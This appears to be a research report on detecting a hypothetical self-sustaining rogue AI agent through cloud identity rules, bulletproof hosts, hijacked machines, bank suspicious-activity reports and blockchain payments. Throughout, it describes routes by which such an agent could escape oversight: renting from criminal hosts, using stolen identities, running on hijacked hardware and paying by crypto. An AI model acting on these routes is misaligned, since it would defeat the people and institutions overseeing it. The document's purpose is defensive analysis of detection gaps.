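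The proposal would cover the invented customer's server. It applies to services, including free trials, on which customers can run software they choose, according to Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024). Providers would have to determine which customers were foreign and record each one's name, contact details, means of payment, IP addresses and times of access. They would also have to report foreign customers who might be training a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity, but not customers who only ran a downloaded model.

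The reporting duty could also conflict with the Stored Communications Act. The digital rights group CDT argues in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that the Act forbids providers from giving the department customers' details without a subpoena or other legal process. The objection is strong because an executive agency's rule cannot override a statute. But it applies only to the reports, and would not stop the government from requiring providers to check customers' identities and keep the results.

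A rule that the Commerce Department issued in November 2026 covers remote access to AI chips, but its purpose is to stop companies from China and certain other countries from renting computing power that they are not allowed to import. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November, and that operators of data centres outside the United States may need to find out who their customers' customers are. Suppliers of the chips must ask whether those data centres serve restricted companies, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign.

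The licensing threshold is far above the invented customer's needs. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", the government's measure of chips' combined processing power. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 760 H100s, and eight come to about 1% of it. The rule also takes into account where a customer has its headquarters, which a data centre could establish without checking whether a person was using the account.

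A requirement to identify customers would make it harder for an agent to sign up and would give investigators a starting point. It would not catch an agent that used a stolen identity or persuaded a person to open the account, because the provider would have verified a real person's name while the agent used the server.

### Closing the account quietly

A provider's simplest response to a suspicious account is to close it, which takes minutes and limits losses from fraudulent payments. Finding out whether the customer was an agent could take days of skilled work that nobody pays for. Publishing the result would invite questions about how the agent got through sign-up and whether the company reads its customers' files. Some hosts ignore complaints and would not even close the account.

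Large cloud providers also have reasons to investigate. Amazon's published accounts of attacks by AI agents help it sell security products. But those accounts drew on decoys and an attacker's open server, so Amazon did not have to reveal a paying customer's private files. One interviewee told Bollinger and colleagues that companies were "deeply unlikely" to share AI safety data voluntarily, and that only regulation would change this. This view is probably too pessimistic about attack data, which security companies already publish, but it is plausible for customers' records.

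When a provider closes an agent's account without telling anyone, the agent can sign up elsewhere, and each host sees only one customer with a bad payment card. In the EU, a host that closes an account for breaking its terms generally has to give its reasons to the customer, which in this case is the agent. An ordinary cloud host does not have to send a copy of those reasons to the public database that online platforms use.

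Closing the account may also destroy the best evidence. Providers usually wipe a disk before renting the machine again, and the disk may hold prompts that would show whether a person had sent the agent. A provider could instead suspend the server and keep a copy of the disk, which discloses nothing and gives the police something to request with a warrant. If the agent had encrypted the disk, the provider would also need to copy the memory before switching the server off, and confidential computing would make the memory copy unreadable. The account records would survive whether the provider closed the account or suspended the server, and US law would let the provider send them to other hosts the same day.

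## Hosts and machines that no cooperative provider watches

A warning from one host to another helps only if the second host acts on it. Bulletproof hosting companies rent servers and internet addresses to customers who pay them to ignore complaints, takedown requests and court orders. Many of those customers run ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A rogue agent that ordinary hosts kept removing could rent from the same companies. No public report describes an agent doing this, so any estimate of how visible one would be has to start from what investigators have learned about these companies' criminal customers.

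### How bulletproof hosting works

CISA's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), written with the NSA, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in five other countries, defines a bulletproof host as one that knowingly markets and leases its infrastructure to cybercriminals. This definition excludes badly run hosts that simply leave complaints unread. Some bulletproof hosts advertise that they ignore US copyright notices, which the security firm Silent Push interprets as a signal that illegal material is welcome.

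Hosts can defeat a complaint without refusing it outright. Some demand so much paperwork that the request stalls. Zservers, a host in the Siberian city of Barnaul, allegedly pretended to cooperate. Intel 471's *Zservers* (2025) recounts a US allegation that a Lebanese company complained in 2023 about a ransomware attack involving a Zservers machine. An administrator allegedly had a colleague change the attacker's address, then told the company that the old one was cut off.

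Many bulletproof hosts also resell capacity that they rent or steal from ordinary hosts. The ordinary host may see only one business customer, sometimes a shell company, and none of the criminals behind it. Blocking the addresses is also difficult. Defenders can block every address under a network's registry-issued identifying number, but CISA warns that a bulletproof host can get a new number in two to five business days and move its addresses there. Blocking a whole network may also cut off honest customers who share it.

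### What the sanctions cases revealed

In 2025, Western governments imposed sanctions on three Russian hosts. Governments do not have to prove their allegations in court to do this.

| Host | First sanctions | What governments alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Zservers, Barnaul | 11 February 2025: Australia, UK, US | Leased addresses to users of the LockBit ransomware; stored data stolen from an Australian health insurer |
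| Aeza Group, St Petersburg | 1 July 2025: US | Hosted ransomware, password-stealing programs and a drug market; leased addresses through a UK company |
| Media Land, St Petersburg | 19 November 2025: Australia, UK, US | Supported several ransomware groups and attacks on US critical infrastructure |

The Aeza allegations come from the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*. In Media Land's case, US prosecutors also unsealed an indictment in July 2026. They put the damage at $62 million, according to Lyngaas's (2026) *US indicts Russians alleged to be at center of major cybercrime network*.

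Investigators learned much of what they know about these hosts from police searches, cryptocurrency tracing and leaks, rather than from the hosts themselves. SC Media reports that in 2022 Canadian police searched a laptop and found a virtual machine that was running an interface for LockBit and was connected to an address sublet from Zservers. The analysis firm Chainalysis traced cryptocurrency from ransomware groups to Zservers, and from there to exchanges that do not check their customers' identities. Around September 2024 somebody leaked Zservers' client and payment details, and the leak included an offer of more than 9,500 client records. Media Land had a similar leak in 2025. Risky Bulletin's *Hackers leak data from major bulletproof hosting provider* describes files on Media Land's past customers, the services they bought and what they hosted.

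The day after the sanctions, Dutch police also seized 127 of the servers that Zservers, a Siberian company, had in Amsterdam. Security Affairs' *Dutch Police shut down bulletproof hosting provider Zservers and seized 127 servers* quotes the police as saying that the investigation had taken over a year and that one server held tools belonging to the LockBit and Conti ransomware groups.

A seized disk would be much more useful for finding an agent than a leaked customer list, where the agent would appear as just another username and email address. The disk might hold the agent's prompts and notes, though police searching it for ransomware tools would have to recognise what they were.

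An employee could say more than either. The US State Department offers up to $10 million for information about Media Land's people, their hacking and any government links. The reward might tempt an employee to talk, but they would have little reason to mention a customer who merely behaved oddly.

### How the hosts carried on

Aeza began moving its IP addresses within a day of the US sanctions. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence firm, tracked the move in the public database of RIPE, the registry for Europe and neighbouring regions. A Serbian company appeared in the database hours after the sanctions were announced, and Aeza started transferring its American addresses to that company. By 4 July a new British company, Hypercore, held some of them. When the Serbian company got its own network number three days later, the registry entry listed Aeza's UK company as sponsor.

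Anyone could look this up, and Silent Push reported detecting the migration as it happened. Even so, the US and UK did not sanction Hypercore until November, according to The Record, about four and a half months after it emerged.

Media Land's owner, Alexander Volosovik, kept his service running for months after the sanctions. The service used fast flux, which hides a customer's server behind a constantly changing set of relay machines. Customers lost the service for several days in late April 2026, around the time a Moscow court had Volosovik under house arrest in a payment fraud case.

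Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) tracked 2,240 domain names that his customers had been using. By June, 1,439 were still active, and 1,156 of those still led to machines Intel 471 had tied to him. Those 1,156 are 52% of the original list. Intel 471's figure of about 80% remaining in place counts only the domains that were still active. Criminals often drop domains quickly anyway, so the outage may not explain all of the losses.

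Zservers stopped taking new orders but told existing customers they could still request service. One forum user scoffed that Zservers had never been bulletproof, because it was only a reseller and a larger data centre could shut it down whenever the police asked.

### What outsiders can still observe

A bulletproof host needs other networks, called upstream carriers, to connect it to the rest of the internet. In 2025 the German carrier aurologic carried about half of the address blocks announced by Aeza's UK company. A carrier in that position can see how much traffic passes and where it goes, and can cut the connection.

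A carrier may have little wish to act against suspect customers on its own. Aurologic's chief executive, Joseph Hofmann, told the investigative newsroom CORRECTIV in 2024 that he waits for the authorities, because if he removed every suspect customer, "at some point I won't make any sales". He denies that his company has a considerable history of supporting bulletproof hosts. Recorded Future notes that EU and German law does not generally require carriers to monitor customers. Aurologic's terms provide for forwarding verified complaints to the customer, which may be the bulletproof host itself.

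A carrier that acts alone might also achieve little, because the host can switch to another. Aeza turned to aurologic after a different carrier, DataCamp, ended its contract. CISA therefore wants carriers to agree on a common code of conduct, check new customers' identities and consider blocking abusive address ranges for a set period, such as 90 days.

Network-flow companies collect summaries of which addresses exchange traffic, when and how much. Combined with scans for known malware, these summaries can reveal the servers criminals use to control infected computers. In October 2025 Recorded Future counted more than 80 such servers on one small network that aurologic connected to the internet. These searches look for known malware, so they would probably miss a self-sustaining agent.

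CISA advises organisations to keep lists of malicious internet addresses and network numbers, and to raise an alert when traffic arrives from one. AI developers could check requests to their models against the same lists. An agent that rented a bulletproof server and used a hosted model would then stand out more than an agent running on Microsoft's cloud, unless it sent its requests through a relay. The developer would still have to distinguish the agent from criminals using the same address.

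### Four places without a cooperative host

The table compares bulletproof hosts with three other kinds of place where nobody helpful holds the records. Most entries for the last two are inferences from how such machines work, because there are no documented cases involving agents.

| Where the agent runs | Who still sees something, and what | What is hardest to learn |
|---|---|---|
| A host that knows its customers are criminals and will not tell | Carriers: traffic volumes and destinations. Registries: the company holding the addresses. Network-flow companies: the server's contacts. Exchanges: payments to the host. Victims: the address behind an attack | Which customer used the server, and whether it was a person |
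| A host in a state that does not answer foreign requests | The state's own police: potentially all the host's records. Foreign carriers and network-flow companies: traffic crossing the border. Registries: the host's name. Banks abroad: payments to it. Victims: its address | The account records, for anyone outside the country |
| A hijacked machine | The owner: a slow machine, a higher bill, strange files. The internet provider and network-flow companies: unusual connections. Victims: an innocent owner's address. Registries: only the owner's network. Payment firms: nothing, since the agent pays no rent | That an intruder is there at all |
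| Privately owned hardware | The owner: everything, if they look. The electricity company: a heavy load. The internet provider and network-flow companies: connections. The hardware seller: a purchase. Victims: a home or office address. Registries: only the internet provider | What the machine is doing, unless the owner talks |

A host in a country that ignores foreign requests may be honest, keep good records and answer requests from its own police. Such a country may also pursue criminal hosts. Russian authorities arrested two of Aeza's founders in April 2025 over the drug market, months before the US acted, and later pursued Volosovik's case for their own reasons. They might find a rogue agent while investigating something else, but would have no obvious reason to tell a foreign government.

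The machines may also be outside the country. Townhall's *Russian Nationals Charged in Sprawling Cybercrime Scheme Targeting U.S. Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Media Land's infrastructure operated from several countries, including Finland, the Netherlands and the United States, where investigators could access equipment without Russia's help.

The main difficulty with a hijacked machine is that its owner may not notice the intrusion. An owner who does notice has no customer to protect and is usually freer to talk about it than a cloud provider. The Stored Communications Act restricts companies that serve the public, so it would not normally stop a business from giving the police, or an AI developer, files that an intruder left on the business's own computer.

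Home computers are poor places to run a large model, however. The 400-gigabyte model from the rented-server example would need at least 17 computers with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory each, and every new token would have to pass through all of them in turn. If each hop took 30 milliseconds, a token would take about half a second, so one chain of reasoning could produce roughly 170,000 tokens a day, compared with the 5 million estimated for a very active agent. The agent could run several chains at once, but internet providers could look for the pattern of 17 households exchanging data all day. A hijacked company server with its own GPUs would work much better, but its owner is more likely to notice when the GPUs are busy, having paid a lot for them.

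When an agent runs on private hardware, somebody may know about it and choose to keep it running. If the agent has broken their rules, they may keep quiet for fear of being blamed for what it did.

A private server with eight data-centre GPUs can draw around 10 kilowatts, or 240 kilowatt-hours a day, about eight times what an average American household uses. The electricity company could see that, but the load would look much like cryptocurrency mining. A smaller model on a desktop computer would not stand out. But if the agent attacked someone directly from the machine, police could ask the internet provider for the subscriber's name and address.

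### Would rogue agents collect in such places?

The main reason to expect agents at bulletproof hosts is that other hosts would keep removing them, and each new sign-up would risk another identity check. Some criminal services are also easy for software to use. Intel 471 describes OtusCloud, which takes orders for virtual servers through a Telegram bot, so an agent might rent a server without dealing with a person.

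Agents could build up at these hosts even if they seldom chose them. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of agents' moves lead to a bulletproof host, where an agent lasts ten months on average, and the rest lead to ordinary hosts, where it lasts two. The share of agents on bulletproof hosts at any one time would be

(0.05 × 10) / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 2) ≈ 21%.

A higher price would be a weak deterrent, because an account that an ordinary host closes after a day is expensive too. There is little evidence on how large the price difference is. Intel 471's description of the market gives only one price, $80 to put a single domain behind a fast-flux service, which doesn't indicate what a server costs.

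The shortage of GPUs is a better objection. The same account mentions virtual servers, domains and relays but no GPUs. Phishing pages and ransomware sites do not need them. An agent running its own large model would probably have to find GPUs elsewhere. It could instead send requests from a small bulletproof server to a hosted model, but the model's provider could then read them.

These hosts may also cheat their customers, though the evidence is mixed. After the outage in April 2026, the criminal forum Exploit banned Volosovik when a customer complained there about him. Zservers had no unresolved complaints from other criminals, according to Intel 471. An agent would still be an easy victim, because it could not go to court and the host might be able to copy its passwords and cryptocurrency keys from the disk.

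Anyone renting from bulletproof hosts risks police attention. Paganini (2025) reports in *Dutch police takes down bulletproof hosting hub linked to 80+ cybercrime cases* that Dutch police seized about 250 servers from a single host. An FBI official told Lyngaas that the bureau was watching where Media Land's customers went next. Intelligence agencies also watch these hosts. Australian intelligence reportedly deleted stolen health data from Zservers while the host's administrators were out for the evening.

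Criminals' choices suggest that such hosts are less attractive than they sound. Of the domains that left Volosovik's machines, 84 moved to Cloudflare, a large American internet company, and others moved to firms such as Amazon and DigitalOcean, even though their owners had strong reason to avoid companies that respond to police requests. Some owners may have used Cloudflare only to relay traffic to a server hidden elsewhere, so the moves don't prove that they gave up bulletproof hosting.

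An agent could plausibly keep its small base server on a bulletproof host, but it is unlikely to keep its model there. The agent might last there for months, and its victims would probably never suspect an AI agent, since an attack from an address with a criminal history looks like the work of a human criminal. Police could improve the odds of finding such agents with little extra work by searching the disks they already seize for model files, prompts and agents' logs.

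## Suspicious activity reports: what banks and payment firms file in secret

A self-sustaining agent has to pay somebody unless it runs on a hijacked machine, and its payments leave records with companies that already have to report suspicious customers. In the United States, these companies file confidential suspicious activity reports (SARs) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. No bank or payment firm has publicly described a self-sustaining agent among its customers, but a firm that had reported one could not lawfully say so. The filing rules and firms' incentives are therefore better evidence than this silence of whether a firm would report an agent.

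The closest published case is an example repeated in Jones Walker's *The Good, The Bad, And The Ugly Of Banking AI* (2026), in which a bank customer's own AI assistant reset their password, changed the settings for approving transfers and moved $100,000 out of the account without the customer's full approval. The example includes no bank name or date, so it is hard to tell whether the assistant was rogue or had vague instructions.

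### What each firm in a payment sees

Suppose a rogue agent sells small programming jobs online under an invented name. It earns about $500 a day and spends $480 of that on the eight-GPU server from the earlier example, paying with a bank card. Three kinds of company handle each payment.

| Company | What it sees | What it normally doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Card network, such as Visa, which passes payment messages between banks | Card number, seller, amount and time, for every bank that issues its cards | The customer's identity documents and other kinds of payment |
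| Payment processor, which handles card payments for sellers | The card and amount, often the buyer's email and internet address, and the same card's use at other sellers it serves | The buyer's income and balance |
| Bank that holds the account | Identity documents, logins, balance, every payment in and out | What the seller supplied |

The bank has the fullest view, but most of the warning signs it could see also fit ordinary fraud. The agent would log in from a data centre, as would a person hiding behind a relay service. Its identity documents might be synthetic, mixing real and invented details, but Orrick's *FinCEN alerts financial institutions of fraud schemes targeting federal student aid programs* (2026) describes human fraudsters who allegedly use AI to make such identities. FinCEN reports that criminal marketplaces sell account creation as a service, so an agent could also buy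 a ready-made account. Small transfers at all hours could also come from thieves testing stolen card numbers.

Honest customers increasingly use agents too. Jones Walker cites 2.5 million US downloads of Meta's Muse agent between 8 and 19 September 2026, and notes that some customers give AI assistants their bank logins. A bank that treated every automated login as suspicious would soon have more alerts than it could handle.

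Spending patterns may be more revealing. Criminals usually withdraw their profits, while a self-sustaining agent would spend most of its income on servers and models. A bank could look for accounts that pay for almost nothing else. This search would also find many small software companies, but the bank could then check whether a real person was behind each account.

### One account from alert to report

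On day 20, the bank's monitoring software raises an alert about the invented account. The account has received 200 payments of about $50, sends money to a hosting company every day, and has never been used to pay for food or rent. The alert goes into a queue, where most alerts turn out to be harmless.

An analyst opens it on day 24. A freelance programmer could have earned the money, and the analyst writes to the customer and gets a polite, plausible answer within seconds. But the Social Security number belongs to a child, and the address is a mail-forwarding shop. The bank now has grounds to suspect a crime and must file a report by day 54, or by day 84 if it has not identified a suspect. The analyst marks the report as identity fraud, describes the payments in a free-text narrative and recommends closing the account.

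The analyst can file a report on the false identity alone, without asking whether a person ran the account. Adding "possible AI agent" would take more work and might make the analyst look foolish. The report's narrative may still mention the instant replies, and FinCEN would then hold evidence of an agent that nobody had recognised.

### The US filing rules

The duty to file comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and covers banks, securities brokers, casinos and money services businesses, among others. Money services businesses include firms that transmit money, exchange currency or provide prepaid cards. The two most relevant rules in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR) are *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* and *Reports by money services businesses of suspicious transactions*.

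| | Banks | Money services businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Usual minimum, counting related transactions together | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Deadline after first detecting the facts | 30 days; 60 if there is no suspect | 30 days |
| Urgent cases, such as ongoing money laundering | Phone law enforcement at once, then file | The same |
| How long to keep a copy | 5 years | 5 years |

The agent's server bill would pass $2,000 on day 5 and $5,000 on day 11. An agent that spent $75 a day on a hosted model would take 27 days to pass $2,000 and 67 days to pass $5,000.

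A firm must report a transaction that meets the threshold only if it also has grounds for suspicion. These include signs that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose and no reasonable explanation. An agent that did honest work through a consenting person's account might give a bank no reason to report it. Banks may also voluntarily report activity below the threshold, but only if it involves a possible violation of law.

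Firms have good reason to report when in doubt. The law protects them and their staff from liability to anyone for filing, while failing to file can be very expensive. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties that year, and Jones Walker mentions a recent $1.2 billion penalty against Bank of America. These incentives encourage firms to file many reports, but give analysts little reason to find out what kind of customer was behind the account.

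### What a filer may not reveal

A bank and its staff may not disclose a SAR, or any information that would reveal one exists, except to certain authorities and in limited other cases. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. If somebody subpoenas a SAR in a private lawsuit, the bank must refuse to produce it and tell FinCEN.

The ban covers the report, but a bank may disclose the facts behind it as long as nobody involved in the transaction learns of the report. A bank could publicly describe an account that seemed to be run by an AI agent, leaving out anything that privacy law protects. Its lawyers would probably object, because readers could guess that the bank had filed a report. Telling an AI developer about the report would be riskier, because if the agent turned out to be the developer's own, the bank might have alerted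 somebody involved in the transaction.

Britain's tipping-off offence, in section 333A of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, is narrower than the American ban, which applies whether or not the disclosure could do harm. A person in a regulated business commits the British offence by revealing a report or a money laundering investigation in a way that is likely to prejudice an investigation. A British bank might therefore be able to discuss an old report once any investigation had ended. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

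### Payment companies outside the duty

Many payment processors do not have to file. The federal definition of a money transmitter excludes a processor that helps sellers collect payment for goods or services, as long as it has an agreement with the seller and uses a clearing system. FinCEN adds that the system must admit only financial institutions that the Bank Secrecy Act regulates. The processor handling the agent's payments to its hosting company would often qualify for this exclusion, though the processor might have to report on its other services, such as money transfers between people.

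A processor might see one device try a dozen prepaid cards at several hosting companies, and would probably just block the device. Four $500 cards add up to the $2,000 reporting threshold, but a business that supplied the cards would notice only if it had supplied all four and connected them.

Card networks must run anti-money-laundering programmes, and a rule that FinCEN proposed in April 2026 covers those programmes. The networks do not have the same duty as banks to file SARs, but some do file, according to FinCEN's figures.

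### Why a report could sit unread

FinCEN received 4.8 million SARs in fiscal year 2025, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million in 2022. It also gave law enforcement and other users about 540 analytical reports. Government agencies searched its data almost 64 million times, mostly through their own systems, so a computer could match a report to a query without anyone reading the report.

Investigators mainly use Bank Secrecy Act filings to learn more about people they already suspect. In fiscal year 2025, 88.6% of the cases that IRS criminal investigators opened had a filing linked to the main subject, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with one. If an AI agent used an invented name, a report on that name might not match anyone investigators already suspect.

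Reports on AI agents would also be hard to find. As of July 2026, FinCEN's list of search terms has more than 80 entries, on subjects as specific as trade in antiquities and human trafficking during the World Cup, but none on AI agents. So one analyst might write "bot" and another "scripted activity", and a search for either term would return many ordinary fraud cases.

Filers get little feedback that could help them improve, so an analyst who wrote "possible AI agent" would probably never learn whether this was right. According to the consultancy K2 Integrity, FinCEN's April proposal leaves out reforms such as more openness about how law enforcement uses reports. FinCEN does hold voluntary meetings with banks and investigators, which in 2025 covered subjects such as fentanyl, Iran and fraud.

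FinCEN's April proposal (FinCEN, 2026) would let firms concentrate on their higher-risk areas. JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* quotes the agency acknowledging that no firm can catch every illicit transaction. The proposal is sensible, but a bank has little reason to treat agents as a higher risk until FinCEN does. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants the government to raise reporting thresholds in line with inflation. Prices have roughly doubled since the $5,000 threshold took effect in 1996, so the new threshold would be about $10,000. The agent's server bill would take 21 days to reach that amount, so a bank that closed the account within three weeks might never have to report it.

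### What a search term changes

FinCEN can make scattered reports easier to find by publishing an alert that gives filers a search term to include. It did this in November 2024 for fraud involving deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. The alert described the schemes and listed warning signs, according to Global Relay's *FinCEN alert on fraud schemes involving deepfake media*. FinCEN asked filers to use the term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD".

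FinCEN noticed a rise in reports about deepfakes before it issued the alert, so it can spot a new pattern in free text. But it had many of those reports, and a handful about agents would be much easier to miss. A report using the deepfake term could already cover an agent that opened an account with AI-made identity documents, but it would sit among many about human fraudsters.

In a July 2026 alert on student aid fraud, FinCEN (2026) told filers to enter a specific term both in a note field at the top of the form and in the narrative, which lets investigators retrieve every report that includes it. Mondaq's *Following The Money* describes what FinCEN learned from 67,540 reports carrying a code from its 2023 alert on human smuggling. Money services businesses filed about 97% of them, and in 57% of those the filer found no verifiable family link between sender and recipient. FinCEN also found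 that the number of reports fell by 62% in 2025, though smuggling may not have fallen as much.

The September 2026 analysis of cryptocurrency investment scams used the same method on 33,904 reports and reached a total of $12.7 billion. That total includes attempted payments and can count the same money more than once, as TechRadar's *US Treasury wants banks to be better at filing cyber scam reports* explains, although *Treasury urges banks to file cyber scam reports* (Greig, 2026) describes it as money stolen from Americans. A count of reports about agents would have the same double-counting problem, because several firms could report one agent.

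Each firm usually saw only one stage of a scam, so FinCEN asked filers to put details such as web addresses and cryptocurrency wallets into structured fields, where computers can match them. In a report on a rogue agent, the most useful details would be its server's internet address and the hosting company it paid, because the host could match those to an account.

Public sources show no FinCEN alert on AI agents by the end of November. An October alert covers payments directed by overseas "agents", but The Hans India's *US warns of risks in overseas money transfers* makes clear that these are human intermediaries. Another alert that month gave banks a term for Iranian abuse of religious charities, according to National Law Review's *Operation Economic Outcast Targets Charity Networks*.

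If FinCEN issued a key term for these reports, it should cover accounts that software appears to run without a real customer behind them. Banks can look for evidence of that, but they cannot see whether anyone instructed the agent. A term for all "AI agents" would soon bring in many reports about people's shopping assistants.

### Sharing between banks

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets registered financial institutions share information with each other to identify money laundering or terrorist activity. If the agent moved to a second bank after losing its first account, the two banks could compare the agent's documents, devices and payments and file a joint report.

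More than 7,200 institutions had registered to share information by fiscal year 2025, up from about 6,100 a year earlier, according to FinCEN's figures for 2024. The number of SARs that mentioned such sharing rose by 36%, to about 65,500, but was still only 1.4% of the total. In June 2026, FinCEN (2026) updated its guidance to clarify how institutions can share information about suspected fraud. This could help them share information about an agent that uses a false identity, since fraud is often easier to establish than money laundering.

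Cloud providers and AI developers cannot join the scheme, which is open only to financial institutions with duties under the Bank Secrecy Act and to associations of those institutions. Two banks could conclude that they had served the same agent but have no one in the discussion who could identify its model.

Law enforcement can also ask banks to search for a suspect's accounts under section 314(a). In fiscal year 2025, its requests covered 6,883 subjects and produced 64,259 matches, or about nine per subject. Such a search could quickly reveal an agent's other accounts under the same name, but investigators can request one only if they already have credible evidence of money laundering or terrorism.

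### Secrecy and what FinCEN could publish

There are strong reasons to keep individual reports secret. A SAR is a lead, not proof of a crime, so publishing one could ruin an innocent customer. Even when an agent runs the account on its own, the report may name someone whose identity the agent stole. A suspect who learns of a report can empty the account, and an agent could do so within seconds. Bank staff might also file fewer reports if customers could find out who had reported them.

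This secrecy depends on FinCEN's own security. CyberScoop's *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline* reported on 25 November 2026 that an intruder had reached some of FinCEN's systems. FinCEN had not said whether the intruder took any data. Network Security Magazine's *U.S. Treasury's FinCEN Takes Some Systems Offline After Cyber Intrusion* says some firms could wait until 30 December to submit filings due on or after 18 November, so a report about an agent could arrive up to six weeks late.

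The cost of secrecy is that the people best able to recognise an agent may never see the evidence. A host with a suspicious server cannot learn that three banks have reported the customer paying for it. Publishing totals would not solve that, but it would tell hosts and developers whether banks were seeing such accounts at all and what to look for. FinCEN already publishes trend analyses under a 2020 law, so it could do this without naming anybody. The most useful figures would be:

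- how many reports used the search term, and how many separate accounts they covered;
- which signs led analysts to suspect software, and how often each appeared;
- how many of the customers turned out to be real people;
- what share of the money went to cloud providers and AI developers.

FinCEN could report very small numbers as "fewer than ten" to avoid alerting someone under investigation. It would also need to publish faster than it has on other subjects. Its smuggling analysis came out more than three and a half years after the alert that created the search term, and its scam analysis almost three years after. An agent's tools and behavior could change completely in that time, so even a simple count every six months would be more useful than a thorough study three years later.

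## Blockchain records, agent payment protocols and agent identity schemes

Banks must keep their suspicious activity reports secret, but anyone can read the payments on most public blockchains. A blockchain is a shared ledger of payments between addresses. An address works like an account number, except that anyone can create one for free without giving a name. An agent that failed a bank's identity checks could use a blockchain address instead, and its payments would stay on the ledger permanently.

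### How analytics firms put names to addresses

Companies such as Chainalysis, TRM Labs and Elliptic are paid to work out who is behind blockchain addresses. They begin by clustering, or grouping addresses that one party probably controls. A single Bitcoin payment can combine coins from several addresses, and the payer has to sign for each, so analysts assume the addresses share an owner. TRM Labs' *Why crypto crime defense has a context problem, not a data problem* lists this assumption among the foundations of existing tools.

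The rule is less useful on networks such as Ethereum, where a transfer normally comes from one address, so analysts there look at who first funded a wallet. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method works badly for agents because companies that provide wallets for agents often fund all their customers' wallets from one account. Unrelated agents can then appear to have the same owner.

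The firms then attach names to clusters using outside evidence. An investigator might buy something from a service and see which address receives the money. Court papers and leaks supply other names. Crystal Intelligence, a competitor, advertises more than 118,000 "field-verified" entities. With enough names, a firm can trace money from cluster to cluster until it reaches an exchange. The exchange has usually checked its customer's identity, may already have filed a report on them, and can give their name to the police.

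None of this shows whether the payer is a person. A signature on a payment proves only that the signer held the private key, the secret number that controls the address. A person pressing a button, a simple script and an AI agent all leave the same record, as Hodge (2026) of TRM Labs points out in *Who's Actually Paying?*. Investigators may need server logs and cloud records to find out who configured an agent, according to TRM Labs' *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime*.

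That article also assumes that a person is always responsible, and tells investigators to ask who benefited from the payments. If a self-sustaining agent spent all its income on servers, only its suppliers would benefit. An investigator following this advice might well conclude that they had not yet found the real beneficiary.

### What the firms publish, and why

Analytics firms sell mainly to exchanges, banks and government agencies, and much of their product is address labels. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Launches Blockchain Intelligence Agents* (2026) reports that Chainalysis has data from billions of screened transactions and over ten million investigations. Anyone can see that one address pays another every day, but identifying the recipient as a hosting company may require a private database.

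These firms can publish more freely than a bank because the ledger is already public and the owner of a suspicious address is rarely their customer. Their regular crime reports also bring them attention. But a government customer that is watching a wallet may want the firm to keep quiet about it, and competitors can use published labels for free.

Most of what they have published about AI concerns human criminals. In 2025, TRM's head of policy told Congress that criminals had not yet put some uses of AI into practice, such as North Korea using agents to find security flaws (*Testimony of Ari Redbord*). By August 2026, TRM was reporting that North Korean hackers used AI to look for such flaws, according to The Block's *AI adoption in crypto crime rose 40% over the past year* (2026).

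In September 2026 Elliptic published eight principles for managing the risks of agents' transactions. It also reported that transactions on "agentic rails" had risen by 522% in three months, but did not explain how it defined these rails or separated agents from scripts. PYMNTS's *Elliptic CEO Says AI Could Overwhelm Financial Compliance Teams* notes that the company had raised $120 million to build automated compliance tools, so Elliptic gains if customers expect a large increase in agents.

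None of these publications describes a rogue agent. Hodge's study is the most useful, because he tests whether agents make the payments that others attribute to them. He examined only payments that used the x402 protocol.

### One x402 payment, from request to delivery

x402 lets software pay for something as part of an ordinary web request, without opening an account with the seller. The name comes from 402, a long-neglected web status code that means "Payment Required". The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase developed the protocol and handed it to a foundation, which began operating in July 2026 with 40 members, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). Nearly all x402 payments use USDC, a stablecoin, which is a token that its issuer promises to redeem for a dollar. Circle issues USDC.

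Suppose that a rogue agent wants to buy a file of market data for one cent. Coinbase's *How x402 works* and PayAI's *x402 Reference* describe what would happen:

1. The agent asks the seller's server for the file.
2. The server answers with code 402 and a payment demand, which gives the price, the token and network, the wallet address to pay and a time limit.
3. The agent signs an authorisation with its private key and repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
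4. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, an intermediary that checks the signature, the amount and the wallet's balance.
5. The server prepares the file.
6. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee. This usually takes about a second.
7. The server delivers the file with a reference number for the transaction.

The authorisation contains the two wallet addresses, the amount, a start and end time, and a random number that prevents anyone from using it twice. It has no field for a name, a developer or a model.

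| Party | What it sees | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | The request, the internet address it came from, the payer's wallet address | It can refuse to deliver |
| Facilitator | Both wallet addresses, the amount, its own customer (the seller) | It can decline the payment |
| Circle | The transfer on the ledger; the identity of customers who buy or redeem USDC directly | It can freeze the USDC at an address |
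| Company hosting the agent's wallet, if there is one | The account details and every payment | It can refuse to sign |
| Public | Both wallet addresses, the amount, the time, the facilitator's address | Nothing |

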